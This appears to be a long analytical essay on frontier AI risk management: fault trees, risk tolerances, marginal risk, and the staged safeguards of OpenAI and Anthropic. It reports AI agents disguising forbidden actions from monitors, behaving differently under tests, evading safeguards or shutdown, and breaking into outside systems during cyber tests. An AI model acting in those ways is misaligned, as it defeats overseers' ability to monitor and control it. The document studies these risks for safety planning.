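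An event tree starts from one event and moves forward, with a branch wherever a safeguard may work or fail. Suppose the weather company's agent comes across a working password it shouldn't have 40 times a year. It uses the password in 10% of these cases, the monitor misses 20% of the uses, and in 25% of the missed cases the agent copies customer data to an outside machine. The expected frequency of that harm is

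40 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.2 a year,

or about once in five years. The calculation also shows where to intervene. A monitor that missed half as many cases would halve the frequency, whereas removing old passwords from the code would stop this chain at the start.

Each figure should be estimated assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. If the company measured the monitor's 20% miss rate on innocent mistakes, but an agent that uses a forbidden password also tends to disguise its activity, the monitor might miss 80% of those cases. The frequency would then be 0.8 a year, four times the first estimate.

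A fault tree starts from the harm, called the top event, and works backward. Here the top event is customer data leaving the company through the agent. Analysts ask what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes. They link causes with OR where one is enough and AND where several must occur together. Data could leave because the agent sends it out OR because an outsider steals the agent's access key. The agent can send it out only if it has access to the data AND it has a route to the outside AND the monitor fails to stop it.

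A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to produce the top event. If the key opens the customer database from anywhere, its theft alone is a minimal cut set, which makes it an obvious priority. The company would not have found it from the event tree, because that tree began with a forgotten password. Campos and colleagues recommend combining event trees and fault trees for AI, and concentrating on the most severe and most probable scenarios.

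### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), nuclear engineers combine such trees with failure rates for pumps, valves and operators. The method works best when engineers can divide a system into parts with known failure rates. They can't yet do that with a large neural network, which may also get around a safeguard in a way that nobody drew on the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore changed the method in three places.

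Assessors start the search for hazards with four aspects of the AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (tools, permissions and surroundings), and the areas of life it could affect. They take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others constant and ask what new harm becomes possible. For the weather agent, they might imagine it with its present skills but with administrator rights over the whole cloud account.

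Assessors also distinguish harm caused by an agent's competence from harm caused by its incompetence. For example, an agent might skilfully gain access to machines it is forbidden to use, or it might delete an archive by mistake. An agent that is good at gaining access but bad at understanding what it has reached may be more dangerous than one with only one of these traits.

They then trace pathways forward from the system and backward from the harm, including how a small technical fault can grow as its effects spread through society. If a dozen forecasters use the same agent, one error could affect all their forecasts on the same day. A shipping company that compared two of those forecasts could miss the error because they would agree.

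The last change is that assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. In the password example, both 0.2 and 0.8 fall in the band from 0.1 to 1 a year, so the mistake about the monitor wouldn't change the result. The band would also hide a fourfold difference, which matters to a company close to its limit. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this loss of precision deliberately. They put breadth before depth, and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

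### What a 2026 workshop left unresolved

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and published the open questions in September 2026. The paper lists many weaknesses, and its co-authors include Wisakanto and others who developed methods under review. It covers catastrophic misuse, mainly cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and some kinds of loss of control.

The experts did not agree on what form a risk model should take. In one leading proposal, analysts build separate scenarios, ask experts how an AI model's score on a test would change the probability of each step, and combine the answers by running many random simulations. Another uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. This represents dependence explicitly, but the number of probabilities needed grows quickly with the number of inputs.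 A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no inputs needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't represent a feedback loop, such as attackers and defenders who keep adjusting to each other.

Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues find this rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But five parameters form ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters form 45. Estimating all of these relationships from poor data may add more uncertainty than it removes.

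A more serious difficulty is that a model of selected scenarios leaves out the harm from all the others. Workshop participants therefore thought that many present methods may give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can help a developer decide which safeguard to adopt first, but it can't show that the total risk is below a limit, which the developer needs to know before it releases a model. Adding detail to the chosen scenarios wouldn't solve this, and might make the estimate look more accurate than it is.

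The inputs are also weak, partly because test scores provide little evidence of how likely harm is. Public records of software vulnerabilities typically omit whether AI played a part in an attack. Few experts know both a field such as virology and how AI systems work in practice. Some researchers have asked language models to stand in for experts, and in some studies the models' estimates have correlated well with human estimates. However, the groups of human experts disagree with one another, and using language models to estimate the danger of language models is somewhat circular.

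Researchers can't test a finished risk model against real outcomes, because the catastrophes it describes haven't happened, but they can check parts of it. For example, they can give novices access to an AI model, measure how much further the novices get in a hacking exercise than without it, and compare the result with the estimate for that step. Jackson and colleagues also favour several imperfect risk models over a single official one. Two risk models may disagree about the expected damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. In the weather example, removing old passwords is worth doing whether the frequency is 0.2 or 0.8.

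### When to leave a risk out

Developers cannot model every risk in the catalogues, so they need a rule for leaving some out. Campos and colleagues would let a developer exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model in question, and would require the developer to document why.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks. The risk should be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable", and a capability must meet all five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories, including biological and chemical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of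 its approach to the most serious risks.

The two rules give different results for slow harms. Suppose that thousands of companies use research agents and stop hiring junior researchers, and that twenty years later few people can check the agents' work. This risk would stay on the list under Campos and colleagues' rule, because scientists don't agree that it is negligible. Under OpenAI's criteria, taken in their ordinary sense, it is plausible, perhaps severe, and partly measurable from employment figures. But it isn't instantaneous, and a government could probably repair much of the damage by paying for training. OpenAI's criteria would therefore exclude it, unless someone could show in advance that the lost skills could not be recovered.

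Manipulation of the public is a harder case. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the 2025 revision removed it from the risks that OpenAI treats as critical. Before Ireland's presidential election that year, a deepfake video falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and the platform took it down after people reported it (World Internet Conference). If a similar video spread on the morning of a vote, the harm would be fast and very hard to undo, so it could meet the last criterion. A gradual loss of trust in all video evidence would be less likely to meet it, though it might do more damage in the end.

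Developers have good reasons to keep the scope narrow. Time and expert attention are limited, and a developer that prepares equally for 1,700 risks will prepare badly for the worst of them. Sudden and irreversible harms deserve priority because slow ones leave time for monitoring and new policy. A developer can also do more about a weapon recipe, which its own safeguards can block, than about the labour market. Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised OpenAI's revision for its clearer categories. Even Jackson and colleagues left job losses and algorithmic bias out of their study.

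The main objection to OpenAI's rule is that it filters risks before anyone has analysed them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog commentary by thezvi, criticises the framework for applying only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The requirement that risks be measurable does the most harm, because the less people understand a danger, the easier it is to exclude. OpenAI has partly allowed for this by adding research categories for abilities such as concealing capabilities, evading safeguards and preventing shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). These all concern the model's own behaviour, so they don't help with slow harm to society.

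The stricter rule also has a loophole. Each developer could truthfully claim that its own agent has a negligible effect on junior jobs, even if the agents together transform a profession. To close the loophole, developers would have to judge such a risk by the combined effect of similar systems. The rule is less burdensome than it looks, since keeping a risk on the list may require only an entry in the company's risk register. Campos and colleagues reserve detailed modelling for the worst scenarios.

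A developer can therefore follow both rules, using the stricter one to decide what stays on the list and criteria like OpenAI's to decide what to prepare for first. A slow harm that doesn't qualify for immediate work would still need someone to watch it and a sign that would prompt the developer to reconsider. For the research agents, that sign might come from a yearly count of junior posts and from reports by junior researchers, who would probably notice the change before it appeared in statistics.

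## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

After a developer has found its risks and modelled the worst of them, it still has to decide whether they are small enough to go ahead. Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would accept. In their view, each developer sets a limit anyway through the safeguards it chooses, but most outsiders can't tell what the limit is.

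### Tolerance, capability threshold and marginal risk

Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its new model, which is very good at finding software flaws, to shut down a power company. The developer could set a risk tolerance, a level of risk it will not exceed, such as a 1% chance per year that criminals using the model cause $500 million of damage. It could set a capability threshold and require stricter safeguards once the model can, for example, break into a well-defended practice network without help. Or it could look at marginal risk, the risk the model adds relative to a baseline, and release the model if criminals could already do the same damage with a rival's model.

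A risk tolerance sets a limit on harm in the world, so it stays the same when the model improves. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, so its size depends on which baseline the developer chooses. A capability threshold is the easiest of the three to test because it depends only on what the model can do.

Anthropic, for example, has set capability thresholds at the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, and at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was well short of the next threshold. The company could also deploy a model that had passed the threshold, once it had put stricter safeguards in place and confirmed that the model didn't need even stricter ones.

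Such a rule doesn't specify the probability of harm that remains once the safeguards are working. OpenAI came closer to setting a tolerance in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. But the definition includes no probability, so it doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-million yearly chance of such a disaster from a one-in-ten chance. Campos and colleagues warn that without a clear tolerance, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards become less adequate.

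### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In US aviation, the regulator sets the limit and manufacturers have to meet it. Campos and colleagues cite the Federal Aviation Administration's rule that a catastrophic failure, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

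Regulators derived this figure from a limit for all of an aircraft's systems combined, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on the matching European rule. A new aircraft's systems should cause no more than one serious accident in ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours. Similarly, an AI developer with a yearly limit of 1% and ten separate routes to disaster could allow only about 0.1% for each route. Risks also add up across an industry. If five developers each just meet a 1% limit, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster in a given year is 4.9%.

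The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* gives two figures for the yearly chance that a plant has one of the worst accidents, those that would give someone outside the site a very high dose of radiation. The upper figure is 1 in 10,000 and the lower one is 1 in a million. A new plant should at least stay below the upper figure, and inspectors won't normally press for further improvements if it is below the lower one. In between, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

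Bands like these may suit AI better than a single limit. A single limit gives developers no reason to reduce risk further once they have met it, but a nuclear operator whose risk falls between the two figures always has a reason to reduce it. The factor of 100 between the figures also leaves room for error in AI risk estimates, which are rough.

The figures themselves are harder to apply to AI. A frontier model might harm far more people than a plane crash, so the same accident rate would mean a much larger risk. Aviation and nuclear power also have natural units of exposure, the flight hour and the plant-year. For AI, the unit could be a year of one model's use or a year of the whole industry's, and the five-developer example shows how much that choice matters.

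Campos and colleagues would eventually like risk tolerances to be expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. For now, they would also accept a probability attached to a described scenario. They illustrate this form with a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. As an actual limit, this would be loose, because it would permit a 65% chance of at least one such attack over ten years.

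### From a tolerance to things a developer can measure

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of a disaster directly, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into quantities that a developer can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes. A key control indicator (KCI) is a proxy for how well safeguards work, such as how far they reduce an attacker's chance of success. The developer sets KRI and KCI thresholds in pairs. If the model reaches a KRI threshold, the safeguards must reach the matching KCI threshold.

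A risk model connects each pair to the tolerance. In an invented example, twenty criminal groups a year try to use a model to cause $500 million of damage. From the model's score on hacking tasks, experts estimate that each group would have a 0.5% chance of success if the model were unprotected. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^20 ≈ 9.5%.

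The developer's tolerance is 1%, so each group's chance has to fall to about 0.05%, because 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^20 ≈ 1%. The safeguards must therefore cut each group's chance by about 90%, which is the KCI threshold for this KRI score.

The tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold all belong to one equation, so fixing any two of them determines the third.

| What the developer fixes | What follows |
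|---|---|
| A 1% tolerance, and a model that gives each group a 0.5% chance when unprotected | Safeguards must cut each group's chance by about 90% |
| A 1% tolerance, and safeguards that cut each group's chance by 80% | The unprotected model may give each group a chance of about 0.25% at most |
| A model that gives each group a 0.5% chance, and safeguards that cut it by 80% | The yearly risk is about 2%, twice the tolerance |

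Campos and colleagues expect safeguards to be the hardest quantity to change in practice, because few exist for the most serious risks. A developer would then have to limit the model's capabilities to stay within its risk tolerance.

Some of the inputs come from outside the model, such as how many groups try to misuse it. If forty groups try instead of twenty, the safeguards have to cut each group's chance of success by about 95%. A developer therefore also has to monitor how many people are trying to misuse the model, and raise the KCI threshold when that number grows.

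The KCI also has to match the risk model. A filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests doesn't cut a group's chance by 90% if the group can keep asking. After ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one request gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A trick published online might also defeat the filter for every group at once. Suppose the filter stops every group in nine years out of ten and none in the tenth. Compared with a filter that fails independently for each group, the average yearly risk is still about 1%, but a year with two or more successful attacks is roughly nine times as likely. A tolerance for "at least one attack" would not reflect this difference.

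To avoid delays, Campos and colleagues recommend that developers do most of this work before training ends. Developers can set the tolerance, build the risk models, choose the threshold pairs and predict which safeguards they will need without the finished model, leaving only the KRI measurements and the open-ended red teaming. This order also helps prevent developers from choosing a tolerance after seeing the test results, when they can always find one that the model meets.

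### Putting numbers on the steps

The 90% in the example is only as reliable as the 0.5% it came from. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The question has to be specific. One of their examples asks which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to raise a crime group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. The answer links a test result the developer can observe to a change in probability that it can't observe.

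Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied this approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine risk models of cyberattacks and divided each attack into steps. Human experts in a Delphi study, and language models standing in for experts, then used an AI model's scores on two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate how many attackers there would be, how often they would attack, how likely they would be to succeed and how much harm they would do. In simulations that combined these estimates, AI made attacks faster and more effective and let attackers reach more targets, though the way it helped differed between risk models.

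Such a study makes the assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute the estimated number of attackers without rejecting the rest. But the probabilities are still judgements, and nine selected scenarios give at best a lower bound on the total risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates its main claims in words rather than numbers. One claim concerns severe misalignment that the company hasn't noticed, where a model pursues seriously harmful aims across all of its behaviour. Anthropic rates this "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take this to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of stopping the harm, which leaves a risk of up to 2%. Another might read it as 0.5% and 80%, which leaves up to 0.1%. Both readings are reasonable, and their upper limits on the risk differ by a factor of twenty. The words avoid false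 precision, but nobody can compare them with a numerical tolerance. Anthropic could keep the words and state a numerical range for each one.

### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

Anthropic's original policy tied each capability level to the safeguards it would need. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger, with the company stopping training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. In February 2026 the company replaced this with more flexible responses, which take into account marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of a competitor's existing model. Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats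 up*.

If developers measure a new model's risk against the most dangerous model already available, the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose each release adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and every developer regards that as negligible. After twelve releases the yearly chance is six points higher, though nobody has broken a rule. A similar problem arises when two models are equally dangerous. Each developer can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, although withdrawing both would remove the whole risk.

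Defenders reply that a decision should depend on what it changes. They argue that if a rival's model is available anyway, a careful developer that stops gives up sales and influence but protects nobody. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that, on balance, it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Anthropic also plans to state in its risk reports when a model poses absolute risk but little marginal risk, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post that otherwise criticizes how little the policy binds the company.

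The defence is strongest when the rival's release is irreversible. If someone has already published the weights of a model that can do the same damage, holding back a second one may achieve very little. The defence is much weaker when the rival could still withdraw its model, or released it because it was following the same rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt a safety practice after losing recruits to a company known for it (Amodei, 2026). If he is right, a developer can't treat its rivals' standards as fixed, because its own decision to stop or go ahead helps to set them.

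A developer can use marginal risk to choose between two safeguards or two release plans without letting it replace the risk tolerance. To keep total risk visible, the developer could also measure each model against a fixed baseline, such as the world before any model had the dangerous capability, and publish both figures together.

### The argument that AGI is beyond risk management

A tolerance, two indicators and a risk model might work for power companies and criminals. There is a serious argument that they can't work for AGI:

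1. To compare a risk with a limit, people need to know how likely the harm is, and AGI has no accident record.
2. The harm could extend to human extinction or a permanent loss of control, so its severity has no upper bound and even a tiny probability may be too much.
3. A failure of this size would allow no second try.
4. Nobody can therefore show that an AGI is within any tolerance, and a framework that claims to do so makes a gamble look responsible.

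Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, illustrates a similar worry with a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour doesn't make the drive safe, and Häggström concludes that the driver has to stop.

Aircraft manufacturers can't observe failure frequencies this low either, because checking an aircraft against the limit would take 114,000 years of flight. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. AI has no equivalent parts, but a developer only needs to show that the probability has an upper bound below the tolerance. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a dangerous failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n at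 95% confidence. A thousand trials without a dangerous failure therefore support a claim that the model fails dangerously less than about three times in a thousand.

This method quickly becomes impractical as the acceptable failure rate falls. By the same formula, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure to support a rate below one in a million, and all of them would have to resemble real use. If a model detects tests and behaves differently during them, the trials don't meet that requirement, however many there are.

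Developers can also set a bound by arguing that a model is incapable of the harm. If it can't keep a complicated plan going for more than a few hours, it probably can't carry out a takeover that needs months. This argument is sound for a weak model but stops holding as the model improves, so developers could rarely use it for AGI.

Structured expert judgement can fill part of the gap if the developer is open about how much the experts disagree. Suppose ten experts estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and their answers range from 0.01% to 10%. Averaging the answers would hide the disagreement, so a cautious developer would use the highest credible estimate as its bound. If that estimate is above the developer's tolerance of, say, 1% a year, the disagreement is a reason to wait.

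A risk tolerance can be stated even for extremely severe harms. Campos and colleagues allow a limit on the probability of a described scenario, so nobody has to put a price on human extinction. But the limit would have to be extraordinarily low. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths a year, not counting anyone who would have lived later. The UK's lower nuclear figure would therefore be far too high here. A lower limit requires more evidence, which raises the problem of the three million trials again.

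If nobody can give a credible bound on the risk, the remaining option is to hold back. This also answers the worry about a second try, since a developer that doesn't proceed doesn't need one. Holding back is an ordinary result of risk management, just as the teachers at the lake would cancel the swim if they couldn't find out how deep the water was. The argument therefore succeeds against any framework that treats a lack of evidence of danger as permission to continue. A framework that requires the developer to show safety first can withstand it, but might not permit AGI for a long time.

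Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because people would lose its benefits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

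Amodei and Häggström disagree largely about the burden of proof. Amodei would stop if he came to believe that safety is impossible, while Häggström would start only when somebody had shown that it is possible. Under deep uncertainty, development would therefore continue under Amodei's rule but not under Häggström's. Amodei's concern about rivals also means weighing the danger of the AGI a developer might build against the danger of the AGI someone else might build if that developer stopped. Neither danger has a reliable bound, so this comparison also rests on judgement.

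### How OpenAI handled its Critical threshold

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two tiers, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Only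 a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, several weeks before it confirmed that the capability threshold had been crossed. This rightly places the burden of proof on showing that the danger is absent. OpenAI responded by restricting who could use what, and went ahead with the release. Capability thresholds are supposed to work this way, and it may have been the right decision. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't include a probability, so outsiders can't tell how often the refusals would have to succeed for the remaining risk to be acceptable.

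### How Anthropic handled its research threshold

The threshold that Anthropic reported crossing in November 2026 concerns the pace of its own research. AI that speeds up AI research could produce more capable systems faster than people can make them safe. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the test in the July 2026 version of the company's policy. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and research automation must be a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. A single model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

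METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. Because the interval includes the threshold of two, a company would have to act on this estimate if its policy is to act unless it can rule out a doubling, but could justify waiting if its policy requires proof of one.

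The choice of indicator also mattered. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress, meanwhile, had not quite doubled. Both figures could have been reported honestly, since people may misjudge their own productivity, and finishing some tasks much faster doesn't speed up everything else by the same amount. If Anthropic had set its threshold at a doubling of self-reported productivity, the company would have crossed that threshold long before. Its policy explicitly distinguishes the two measures.

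In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed it by November. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The threshold is an early warning, so a developer may cross it while the present risk is still within a sensible tolerance.

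Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, reported the change in its filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In a technical report dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

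Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. Benchmark scores measure progress only after the research behind it has finished, so a company that waits for them may act too late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

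For a company in this position, Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to search the records for threats from staff and AI systems, pursue ambitious security research, and systematically test the company's models for alignment. Anthropic keeps these plans separate from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. In the November filing, it said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

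At the end of the month Amodei announced a more concrete step. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time and that the company has also pushed back the training of its next model. Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. Even if it took six more generations of models to get from the start of full self-improvement to a decisive level of capability, which he considers optimistic, the delays would total 84 days.

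Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step, so its length may matter less than the condition for ending it. A fixed wait ends on a set date, whatever the company has learned. Under Campos and colleagues' scheme, Anthropic would start using the model only when its safeguards met the required KCI threshold, whether that took three days or a year.

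## Safeguards and the evidence needed to proceed

A KCI threshold sets how well safeguards must work, but the developer still has to choose them and show that they meet it. Both tasks change as a model moves from training to use by employees and then to public release.

### Containment, deployment safeguards and assurance

Containment limits what a model can access and who can access it, through measures such as isolated machines, narrow permissions and tight security around the model's weights. Deployment safeguards limit what happens when people use the model. A developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run filters called classifiers that block requests the model would otherwise answer, or offer the riskiest abilities only to vetted users. Assurance means checking whether the model and the other safeguards behave as intended, for example by testing the model's alignment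 or trying to break the containment.

A framework has to specify when each kind of safeguard applies. Containment has to be in place before training starts, because a capable agent can cause harm long before anyone sells it. Deployment safeguards have to start with the first user, who is usually an employee or contractor. Assurance continues throughout, since test results go out of date whenever the model gains a new skill or tool.

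A framework should require evidence of how much traffic a safeguard covers, as well as how well it scores on tests. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But it overlooked its contractors, whose chats the classifiers did not cover until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If a filter blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but runs on only 90% of traffic, and dangerous requests are spread evenly across all traffic, about 11% of them get through.

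### OpenAI's staged review

In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI called its original Preparedness Framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports. A scheme covering every stage followed on 18 November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has four layers:

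- model alignment, which is training that makes the model act as its developer intends;
- sandboxing, which confines the model to a closed environment with few permissions;
- blocking safeguards, which stop a particular output or action before it takes effect;
- monitoring, which looks for mistakes and unsafe behaviour in the model's reasoning and actions.

A model passes through three stages and needs a safety review to move from one to the next. At each review, OpenAI evaluates whether the layers together are sufficient for what the model can do and access. The table also draws on the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which describes the access models get inside OpenAI.

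| Stage | Who uses the model | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers who train and test it | Sandboxed machines with no live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
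| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Whatever users and products connect to it | Alignment and system-level controls |

OpenAI relies on sandboxing first because it can't yet trust the model's alignment during training. It isolates training from the underlying computers and the internet, and regularly has its strongest models attack the containment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards, also call for tamper-proof records and for serious alerts that reach someone on call and automatically pause the run.

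The risks of internal deployment are probably the easiest to underestimate. Employees are generally trustworthy users, but they give the model access to the company's own code and messages, which outside customers cannot do. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

Monitoring works only if a model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing. For example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. OpenAI calls this property monitorability and measures it during training and again before deployment. It has since proposed that all frontier developers show sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. This is a sensible place to start, because a loss of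 monitorability would weaken the evidence at every later threshold.

The scheme is less clear about who decides. Under the April 2025 framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In the November account, decisions about the stages "may be reviewed" with that group. If the review is optional, a model could advance without it. A framework should name the reviewer for each transition and give that reviewer the power to block it.

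### Why layers do not simply multiply

OpenAI uses several layers so that others can prevent or limit the harm when one fails. How much this helps depends on why the layers fail. Suppose a model attempts a harmful action that any one of three safeguards could stop, and each safeguard fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1% of cases. Now suppose half of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables all three. That cause occurs in 5% of cases, so the harmful action succeeds at least 5% of the time, fifty times as often as the first calculation suggested. Separate failures that happen to coincide add only about 0.01 percentage points.

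A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 5%, while one that also fails 10% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to 0.5%. A developer that wants to add a layer should therefore first check what it would share with the existing ones, such as network settings, a supplier or an assumption about where the model is running.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One evaluation partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so safety depended more on isolating the tests. Anthropic had also told Claude that it was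 in a simulation with no internet access. The misconfiguration removed the isolation and made that statement false, which probably gave the models less reason to hold back.

OpenAI's "Control Room" can stop further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs its models, so it doesn't depend on each research team having written a working shutdown routine.

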